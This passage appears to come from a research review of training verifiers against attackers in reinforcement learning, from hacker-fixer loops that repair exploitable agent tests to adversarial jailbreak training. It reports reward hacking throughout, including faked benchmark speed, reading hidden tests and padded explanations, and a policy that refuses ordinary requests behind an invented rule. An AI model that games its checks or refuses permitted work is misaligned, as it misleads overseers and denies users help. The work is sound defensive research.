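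The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It stops early with the status "robust" if three attacks in a row fail, provided it has already accepted at least one repair and no earlier attack on the current version earned full reward. It can also stop if the judge repeatedly finds that the hacker completed the task properly.

### Weak repairers against strong attackers

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested the result against three stronger models. They chose 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the published exploits were supplied together as hints.

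| Model | Verifier | Honest | Attack, no hint | Attack, published exploits | Attack, can read the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Original | 90.5 | 43.5 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| | Separated | 91.2 | 19.9 | 3.9 | 89.9 |
| | After the loop | 92.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| | Separated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| | After the loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
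| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 83.3 |
| | Separated | 81.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 78.4 |
| | After the loop | 79.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 40.2 |

Separating the tests from the agent provided most of the protection against published exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 rounds without separation, Opus 5 still succeeded with those exploits 82 percent of the time. The first paper probably had limited success against the same eight exploits largely because its fixers were patching tests that the agent could still reach.

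Separation alone did little against attackers that could read the tests, and the improvement came from the loop. After the loop, Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1 percent of attempts, and at least one of its three attempts worked on 72 percent of tasks. The repaired tests are therefore much harder to exploit without reading them, but for most tasks they are far from sound.

Results on two other benchmarks were similar. On KernelBench, attacks without hints almost never succeeded after the loop, while attackers that could read the tests succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from the SETA collection, attackers that could read the tests succeeded in 66 to 74 percent. Honest success fell more on SETA than on Terminal-Bench. For Gemini, it fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent on SETA.

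Letting the hacker read the tests was essential. When the repairs were made against a hacker that could not read them, Opus 5's attack success rate with access to the tests ended at 91.2 percent instead of 63.1. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three checks on repairs one at a time, only rerunning stored solutions clearly protected honest work. Removing all three reduced honest success to 71.2 percent, so the checks seem to overlap.

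More rounds helped, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5's success rate when reading the tests fell from 96.1 to 76.8 percent in the first two rounds, then to 63.1 percent over the next thirteen. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and making one repair at the end, with the same checks on the repair. This left the rate at 83.3 percent. The loop lowered the rate further, but it also cost about six times as much.

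The loop cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, $1.65 per SETA task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers.

### When the judge is wrong

If the judge mistakes an exploit for a legitimate solution, the fixer doesn't repair the flaw. The opposite mistake leads the fixer to block correct solutions. In the first paper, the fixer was also the judge, and the loop ended with the task marked robust after it judged three attacks in a row to be legitimate. GPT-5.6-Sol decided which attacks in the final tests, including its own, were real exploits, so the reported success rates also depend on its judgment.

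*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in a separate pipeline for coding tasks. When the attacker had not seen the reference fix, 31 percent of the "exploits" that passed the tests were the reference fix. Models also wrote new tests to block exploits, and 62 percent of these tests failed on the correct solution. A judge then assessed whether tests blocked their exploits, but its positive verdicts were right only about half the time in the cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

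Rajan's remedy requires each new test to pass on the reference solution, which checks completeness for one known case, and to fail on the exploit, which checks soundness for another. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding agent. Language models had decided which fixes were wrong, so the procedure still relies partly on a judge.

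Another approach is to plant known weaknesses in the tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does. A program can then detect when an agent exploits them, without a judge. This measures how readily an agent cheats, but it cannot find weaknesses that nobody planted.

### When the attacker gives up

When a loop stops because its hacker failed three times, those failures depend on the hacker's ability as well as the quality of the tests. In the first paper's KernelBench experiments, the verifier met the loop's criterion for robustness after two rounds when repairs were not shared and the hacker could not read the code. Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61 percent of its attacks without hints, the same rate as before any repair. Rajan likewise found exploits on 22 percent of 49 coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, and on 58 percent with the newer Sonnet 5.5.

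The rules in the second paper are stricter, but they did not prevent the same problem. On one KernelBench task, the hacker learned to give correct answers during the correctness checks and fast but wrong ones during timing, so the fixer added checks during timing. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new inputs for every run. Three more attacks failed, and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later got a high score by moving the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

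Each of those repairs blocked one way of faking speed but left others open. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish blocking a recorded exploit from blocking all access to the information it exposed. In one of their tasks, a repair blocked access to a hidden test through the project's history, and the recorded exploit failed when rerun. But the container held a second readable copy of the test, which one of seven new attempts found. They recommend running agents afresh after every repair, although their evidence comes from only three tasks.

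Training can also expose problems that an earlier audit missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its environments before training, followed by 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during training.

### Policies trained on repaired tests

Neither paper on the hacker-fixer loop trained a policy on its repaired tests. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work. Other studies that compared training on original and stricter tests found conflicting results.

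*Arctic-SWE* (2026) began with 21,099 coding tasks, of which 17,861 had tests that rejected the original bug and accepted the reference fix. On 5,351 of those, a plausible but wrong fix still earned full reward. *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests to reject such fixes, then compared training with the original and strengthened tests on the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1 percent of problems in a separate benchmark after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests reached at most 55.5 percent in 350 steps. The model trained with the original tests had also appeared to master more of its training tasks, 40.9 percent compared with 29.0 percent, which suggests that it passed some of them with wrong fixes.

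*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no benefit from training with stricter tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on short programming exercises, using either about three original tests per exercise or about a hundred generated ones. The stricter tests improved its results on new exercises by only 0.20 percentage points, and Zhang estimated a likely upper limit of 0.75. The original tests did reward bad code, since about half of the solutions that passed only those tests were wrong. But the share of such solutions did not grow during training, so the model does not seem to have learned to exploit the tests.

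The studies may disagree because their settings differ. Zhang's models wrote single functions and had no environment to explore, whereas the agents in *Arctic-SWE* worked in whole software projects. Both studies compare how many problems the trained models solved, which does not show whether the models had become less inclined to cheat.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Before training, an agent searched the environments for exploits and the developers fixed them, repeating until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the final training run. However, the contribution of the repairs is unknown, because training also gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero and no comparison run used unrepaired environments.

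## Verifiers updated with the policy but without an attacker

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute and requires a way to tell a successful attack from a good answer. A simpler way to keep a verifier up to date is to continue training it on the policy's current outputs. The natural comparison is a verifier that never changes, and three studies from 2026 measured in detail what policies learn when trained against a fixed verifier.

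### Rubrics graded by a weak and a strong model

A rubric lists separate criteria for a good answer, such as whether a reply about chest pain tells the reader when to call an ambulance. The verifier decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies, which were not used in training, graded the same answers.

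At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent with no upward trend.

Testing the verifier before training would have made its errors look less serious. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. That figure covers all criteria, while the later ones cover only new credits, so they are not directly comparable. The new credits, however, are the ones training reinforces. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200. By step 450 it had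 lost a quarter of its improvement, although its training reward was at or near its highest.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar. In about a third of the errors, a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. The mix barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have led the verifier to make more of the errors it was already prone to, rather than new kinds.

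Even with the strong verifier, training did not make the medical answers better overall. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Updating the verifier would not help, because the problem is in the rubrics.

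### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the frozen judges. Policies learned to exploit every judge that gave a score straight away, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most training scores reached the maximum while the gold standard's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

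When the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the policies learned to produce outputs that fooled the gold standard as well. The gold standard's scores now rose too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then fast, so the problem appeared to be solved. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add text approving of its own refusal. The gold standard still missed this pattern after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target it. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a stronger model's outputs about 90 percent of the time.

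Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Reasoning judges also needed to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning first. When Liu and colleagues trained them on its scores alone, policies exploited them in the usual way and did not fool the gold standard. The imitation may have passed on the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges.

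### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Both of those studies used models as the reference, and the second shows that this can go badly wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward. An access-control program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The policy has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers can work out exactly which ones mattered. The true reward is an F1 score, which combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of a minimal set of deciding features that the explanation cites.

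Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against one of seven flawed verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every output, but its scores did not affect training. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
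| Outdated rules | One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model extracts the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Related features look the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | Misreads citations at random | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 |
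| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The sufficiency check is the clearest case of hacking. If three features are enough to determine a decision, an explanation that cites only those three gets full marks from both verifiers. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, still gets full marks for sufficiency, but its true reward is only 0.55. The policy learned to pad its explanations, which in one run went from citing about five features to more than eight. In the other run, the flawed verifier's final score on new cases was 0.94, while the true reward was 0.667.

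The decision-only verifier harmed training in a different way, by giving nearly every explanation the same reward, since nearly all of them stated the decision correctly. As a result, the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated verifier often gave the wrong score but did no harm, because training compares explanations of the same decision with each other, and this verifier usually ranked them correctly.

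Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with other software, hardware and models. The sufficiency check lowered true reward relative to exact training in all ten runs, but the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original work. None of the explanations they tested accounts for this difference, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

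A fixed verifier can also become less accurate without being exploited, because the policy's remaining mistakes get subtler as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one verifier whose true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it checked got stronger. Out of 100 wrong answers, it would have accepted 32 at first and 83 later.

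The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked mathematics solutions. The 0.68 is for wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and the 0.17 for wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the whole solution.

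This comparison uses two finished models, not one model at two points in its training, so it cannot show how quickly a verifier falls behind. But the pattern held for nearly all of the 15 verifiers and in three subject areas, so a policy that improved a lot during training would probably follow it too.

### Training the verifier on the answer key

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between three updates to a policy and one to a verifier. The policy solves a mathematics problem in steps, and the verifier writes a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. The policy earns reward for matching the answer key and for its steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $+1/K$ if the verifier approves it and $-1/K$ if it does not. A four-step solution with one rejected step therefore earns 0.5 for its steps, and splitting the work into more steps does not raise the maximum.

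The verifier earns reward when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, and some reward for following the required format. No one labels the individual steps. The method relies on the verifier learning to judge steps correctly because that helps it reach the right verdict. This happened to some extent. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with marked errors, the trained verifier scored 43.9, against 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

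At first, most of the policy's solutions are wrong, and in early attempts the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. *RL Tango* prevents this by giving more weight to whichever verdict is rarer. To limit reward hacking, it also reduces the influence of the step verdicts on the policy from 10 percent to 0.1 percent during training, so by the end almost all of the policy's reward comes from the answer key.

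Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1 percent, compared with 37.0 percent for training on the answer key alone. The most striking result was a doubling of the score on the 2025 AIME competition, but only from 3 to 6 problems out of 30.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model to do both jobs. For each programming problem, it writes four solutions, then looks at them in pairs and scores each one. Running the test cases shows which solutions are right, so the tests anchor the verifier as well as the solver. If $v$ is the model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for that score is

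$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - |v - y| & \text{if } |v - y| \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct solution scored at 0.9 earns 0.9, but one scored at 0.7 earns nothing. Without the cut-off, a score of 0.5 would always earn half the reward, and the model could end up giving every solution that score.

Using one model both to write solutions and to verify them causes a second problem. If it compares two wrong solutions, it can earn a high verification reward by submitting empty programs and correctly scoring them as wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one correct solution. A sneaky prover would never cause this problem, because it gets no reward for a wrong answer that is easy to spot.

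### Grading proofs, then grading the criticisms

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek first had human experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and then predict the experts' score. The verifier's score served as a reward for the policy that wrote the proofs.

Under this scheme, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a 0 earns full reward even if the faults it describes do not exist. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults are real and justify the score, and its rating became part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier gave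 those ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than new ratings by experts would be.

As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to label. The verifier then checked each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these faults, and a high score if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts, so the labels came from the system's own repeated judgement instead of human judgement. Repeated checks can catch a fault that the verifier detects one time in five, but if it never detects any fault in a flawed proof, that proof enters the training data as correct.

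### Learning from the majority

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither answer keys nor experts. One model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The same model then verifies up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. The problem stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are favourable. The model earns reward as a solver for giving the majority answer, and as a verifier for accepting the majority's solutions and rejecting a solution with the rarest answer.

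Early in training, majority labels can produce mostly correct rewards even when the labels are often wrong. Suppose the most common answer is wrong but only 3 of the 32 solutions give it, one solution is right, and the other 28 have various wrong answers. Those 28 correctly earn nothing, so only four rewards are mistaken. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 37 percent of the labels but 92 percent of the rewards were right at the start of training.

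The advantage disappears as the answers converge. For example, a problem might ask for the final price when a shop raises a $100 price by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent. The right answer is $96. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give $100 because the model treats the two changes as canceling out, while 7 give $104 and 5 give $96. The provisional label is then $100. The verifier is the same model and prone to the same mistake, so it accepts six of the eight solutions it checks, and the problem stays in training.

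The 20 wrong solutions now earn reward and the 5 right ones do not. The verifier's six mistaken verdicts also earn reward, while the two correct ones earn nothing. Because $96 is the rarest answer, the verifier also earns reward for rejecting it. A few updates later, perhaps 28 solutions say $100 and all eight verdicts approve. Agreement among the solutions has risen from 62.5 to 87.5 percent and the verifier looks more confident, so the signals available during training can't distinguish this from learning. With an answer key, all 20 wrong solutions would have earned nothing in the first round.

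If the verifier had rejected five of the eight, the problem would have dropped out of that round. That would have stopped the mistake from being reinforced, but it wouldn't have taught the model that the answer is $96.

Pan and colleagues found that the verifier's filtering improved with training. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong solutions it caught rose from about 22 percent to nearly 50, while it discarded only about 5 percent of the right ones. The share of correct labels rose from 75 to 88 percent. With majority voting alone, that share stayed around 70 percent, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80. Although the trained verifier still missed about half of the wrong solutions, it avoided some of the majority's errors, probably because finding a flaw in a written argument is sometimes easier than writing an argument without one.

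Rewards can become much less accurate in longer runs. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study in the survey, true labels for just 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

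### Frozen and updated verifiers compared

The case for updating the verifier rests on experiments that hold it fixed and change nothing else. Few of them quite manage this.

*RL Tango* used a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, for which a program can produce every correct step. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and ended up less accurate than a policy trained without a verifier. With the policy frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving, presumably because it had no new kinds of solution to learn from. The frozen verifier judged steps badly from the start, so the first result shows the harm done by a poor verifier, not necessarily by freezing one. A verifier trained to a good standard and then frozen would have been a fairer comparison.

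Pan and colleagues report a similar comparison for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt and the percentage it solved after checking and, if necessary, revising its answer. MATH500 and AMC test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.0 / 71.9 | 36.0 / 38.6 | 32.9 / 33.6 |
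| Verifier not updated | 64.6 / 64.6 | 34.3 / 34.4 | 29.1 / 29.3 |
| Verifier updated but not used to filter labels | 67.1 / 70.3 | 34.6 / 38.1 | 29.6 / 29.4 |
| Majority vote only | 65.1 / 65.0 | 31.1 / 30.9 | 30.9 / 30.7 |

Without updates, the verifier barely helped with revision, and on MATH500 the model did no better than with a plain majority vote. But on the two mathematics sets, most of the gain after revision remained when the verifier kept learning but no longer filtered the labels, so cleaner labels explain only part of the gain. Since the same model writes and checks solutions, practice at checking them may also make it better at writing and revising them.

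*V1* makes a cleaner comparison. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, each to solve problems and compare solutions. One compared its own current solutions, and the other compared solutions that the starting model had written before training. The first did better on all three programming benchmarks, which suggests that fresh examples matter, not just practice at verification. However, the benchmarks measure the whole system, so some of the difference may come from writing better solutions rather than choosing better between them.

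When the reward comes from the model itself, updating the scorer along with the policy may only delay exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reward was the model's confidence in its own output. A policy exploited a frozen copy of the scorer at around step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the policy was not exploited in the run's 150 steps. In longer runs by other groups, rewards of this kind collapsed.

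### Mistakes the policy makes and mistakes an attacker looks for

An updated verifier learns from the errors in the policy's work, and how often each error appears depends on the policy's incentives. In *RL Tango* and *V1*, the policy earns most of its reward for correct answers. Its wrong answers are mostly failed attempts at a correct one, and nothing pushes the policy to make them persuasive.

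Suppose one kind of false argument fools the verifier every time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 solutions. If each update of the verifier uses 1,000 solutions, the argument appears about once every ten updates. A sneaky prover that found the same argument would earn a high reward for it and soon use it in most of its answers. The verifier would then see hundreds of examples in one batch, all labelled as incorrect.

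A policy can act as an accidental attacker if the verifier's score is a large part of its reward. It then drifts towards outputs the verifier overrates, and those outputs enter the verifier's next batch of training data. OpenAI's 2024 runs with the raw-score reward worked this way, and they mainly protected against the same kind of attack. This method also needs correct labels. With majority labels, an exploit that most of the solutions share is labelled as good work in the training data.

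A verifier trained cooperatively with a prover may work only with that prover, like the verifiers in the 2021 toy tasks that accepted every false claim from a dishonest prover. The verifiers in *RL Tango* and *CoVerRL* also got better at judging other models' solutions, so they had learned more than conventions shared with their own prover. But those solutions were not written to fool a verifier, and the reported tests included no attacker trained against the finished verifier.

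## What adversarial co-training can and cannot guarantee

The theorems of 2021 and 2024 describe a verifier that accepts good proofs and that no prover can fool. A trained network has that guarantee only if five conditions hold: training can produce a perfect verifier, the prover can write any output, the prover finds its best response to the verifier, the correctness labels are true, and training reaches the equilibrium. Real systems fall short on all five to some extent.

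### What goes wrong without each condition

The proof by Anil and colleagues works only if an imperfect verifier can do better by switching to a perfect one. If no perfect verifier is available, the equilibrium is only the best compromise the network can achieve.

Suppose a small verifier only has time to either redo a solution's arithmetic or compare its equations with the wording of the problem. If it always uses the same check, a sneaky prover makes the other kind of mistake and succeeds every time. The verifier's best strategy is to pick a check at random for each solution, which lets half of the wrong solutions through. This is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy, but the verifier is far from sound.

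The theorem by Kirchner and colleagues assumes provers that can write every possible solution. A language model cannot, which weakens both halves of the guarantee. The verifier gains nothing by requiring rigorous proofs if the prover cannot write them, and training gives it no incentive to reject false arguments that the prover cannot write. Kirchner and colleagues accept the second limit deliberately, because they want to know whether one system can rely on another of a certain size, architecture and training method. A verifier trained against one model therefore has no guarantee of working against a later model.

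A prover may also be able to write a false argument that would fool the verifier but never find it, because training reinforces only what the prover has already written. Suppose such an exploit turns up once in a billion solutions, and nothing similar earns a reward along the way. If the prover writes ten million solutions during training, the chance that the exploit appears is about 1 percent. The verifier can therefore reach zero training loss and still accept the exploit.

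The proofs hold for any rule that marks solutions as right or wrong, including a faulty answer key, so if some labels are wrong, the best possible verifier reproduces the errors. Accurate labels may still leave out something a user needs. The 2024 experiment judged correctness by the final answer alone, so even an ideal verifier could accept a right answer at the end of a nonsensical derivation. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not necessarily capture everything people want from legibility.

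Finally, training may not reach the equilibrium. Even in the small erasure-channel game, training has been proven to reach the verifier-leading equilibrium only when it starts nearby. Kirchner and colleagues had no such guarantee for their language models and aimed for an approximate local equilibrium, in which neither model can gain much by changing slightly.

### A verifier that goes round in circles

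Training can also fail to converge. Suppose the verifier that has time for one check cannot choose its check at random. In each round, the developer retrains it on the attacker's latest solutions, then retrains the attacker against the new verifier.

| Round | Mistakes in the verifier's training data | What the verifier learns to check | Mistakes that fool it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False arithmetic | Arithmetic | Misread problems |
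| 2 | Misread problems | Wording | False arithmetic |
| 3 | False arithmetic | Arithmetic | Misread problems |
| 4 | Misread problems | Wording | False arithmetic |

Round 3 is the same as round 1, so the two models repeat the same cycle forever. Each new verifier catches all the mistakes in its training data, which looks like success, but the next attacker beats it completely.

Training on old attacks as well as new ones solves the problem if forgetting is its only cause. Suppose the verifier has time for both checks but learns only the one its current data require. If the developer keeps the false arithmetic from round 1 in the data for round 2, the verifier learns both checks and neither exploit works any more. The replay buffer in the hacker-auditor game and the earlier provers' solutions in OpenAI's experiment both serve this purpose.

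Training on old attacks does not help a verifier that has time for only one check, because the verifier must still miss one kind of mistake and the attacker will switch to that kind. It also offers no direct protection against an exploit that no attacker has found.

Replaying examples from earlier rounds takes some tuning. In OpenAI's experiment, each new round left less room for these examples, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the proportions by checking whether the verifier became more robust from round to round. The steady improvement they report for their main setup therefore partly reflects that choice, and other proportions might have produced less steady improvement.

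The attacker's success against the current verifier is a poor measure of progress, because it can stay level whether both models are improving or just cycling through the same strategies. The verifier's reward can also mislead, since it rises when the attacker stops improving. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested each side against opponents from other stages of training. In its main experiment, attackers hide security weaknesses in changes to a program, and defenders review the changes. The attackers' evasion rate stayed roughly flat against the current defenders, averaging 0.14, but rose from 0.19 to 0.37 against the defenders from the start of training. The defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62 to 89 percent, so both sides had improved.

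Pahwa and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They used the same method to train a guard, a model that blocks harmful requests before they reach a chatbot, against attackers that reword the requests. The final attacker got past the finished guard and obtained a harmful answer in 9.3 percent of attempts. The attacker from halfway through training succeeded in 6.4 percent, and the one from a quarter of the way through in 5.1 percent. If the guard had been forgetting how to block earlier attacks as it learned to block new ones, at least one of the older attackers would probably have done better than the final one.

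### What a thousand failed attacks prove

Since the theorems do not cover a trained verifier, developers have to test it by attacking it. Suppose one attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest rate that still gives the result a 5 percent chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.003.$$

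The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the attacker's success rate is at most about 0.3 percent. But at that rate, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts is

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 0.95.$$

A verifier can therefore get a perfect score on the test and still have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once over the next thousand attempts. Bringing that figure down to 5 percent would take about 58,000 failed attacks in a row. A policy in reinforcement learning may make millions of attempts, and one success can be enough to start reinforcing the exploit.

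The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If an attacker has ten ideas and words each of them a hundred ways, the thousand attempts may amount to little more than ten independent tests, and ten failures rule out only success rates above 26 percent. The hacker-fixer loops for agent tests can stop after three failed attacks in a row, which would rule out only success rates above 63 percent even if the attacks were independent.

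More attempts by the same attacker tighten the limit only for that attacker. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model together with an attacker that reworded requests to get harmful answers. The table shows how often four sets of attack prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B before and after this training.

| Attack prompts | Before (%) | After (%) |
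|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| Do Anything Now | 49.3 | 42.0 |

Training barely improved the model's resistance to the fourth attack, the "Do Anything Now" prompts, although the first three results would lead a developer to expect a low figure. These prompts come from the internet, and many tell the model to play a character who has no rules. Three other defences, tested on a slightly older Llama model, held the prompts' success rate to 1 percent or less, so resisting them was possible, but one of those defences also made the model much less useful.

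The attacker's access to the model also matters. Paulus and colleagues trained a second chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the same way, deliberately covering only readable attacks. After training, an attack that wrote ordinary readable prompts succeeded on 7.2 percent of requests. Another attack, which used the model's weights to search for text that didn't have to be readable, succeeded on 25.3 percent.

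### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Adversarial training takes less compute if the attacker stays fixed. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on the drawbacks of fixing it. Their defenders are guards, chat models and code reviewers rather than verifiers of correct answers, and none of them supplies the reward for training another policy. The results may therefore apply only partly to verifiers that do these jobs.

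In the guard experiment, Pahwa and colleagues trained one guard against an attacker that kept learning and another against a frozen attacker. The final version of the learning attacker succeeded in 9.3 percent of attempts against the first guard, 18.6 percent against the second, and 27.8 percent against WildGuard, another group's guard that was not involved in the training. The comparison is not entirely fair because the first guard had trained against earlier versions of this attacker, though the attacker had also trained against earlier versions of that guard.

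Their code-review experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the reviewers on four applications that none of them had trained on. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable changes a reviewer flags and the share of safe changes it passes, so guessing scores 50 percent. Ordinary supervised training gave 59.3 percent. Adding a frozen attacker raised this to 60.8 percent, and adding one that kept learning raised it to 64.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the attacker continuing to learn.

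Paulus and colleagues found a smaller and less even effect. In one version of their training, the attacker learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. The table compares this version with the full method and two other variants, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender.

| Successful attacks (%) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
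| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Latest weights write the training examples | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training against the attacker that learned only the format protected the defender almost as well on HarmBench as training against the one that kept learning, but left it about twice as vulnerable on WildJailbreak. The other two changes did more harm. The full method generates training prompts and responses using a moving average of each model's recent weights. Paulus and colleagues suggest that using only the latest weights makes the models overfit to recent changes, much like a verifier that learns only from the latest attack.

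The attacker's strength also makes a difference. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter chat model against attackers of two sizes. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 8.1 to 4.7 percent and that of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7 to 21.2 percent. Some of this reduction may reflect greater caution, since the model trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8 percent of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 95.6 percent for the other model.

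In another test, Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's preliminary training, so both models started as beginners. The average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, though results varied widely across the three runs. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender soon wins nearly every time. Its responses then all earn about the same reward, which gives it little to learn from.

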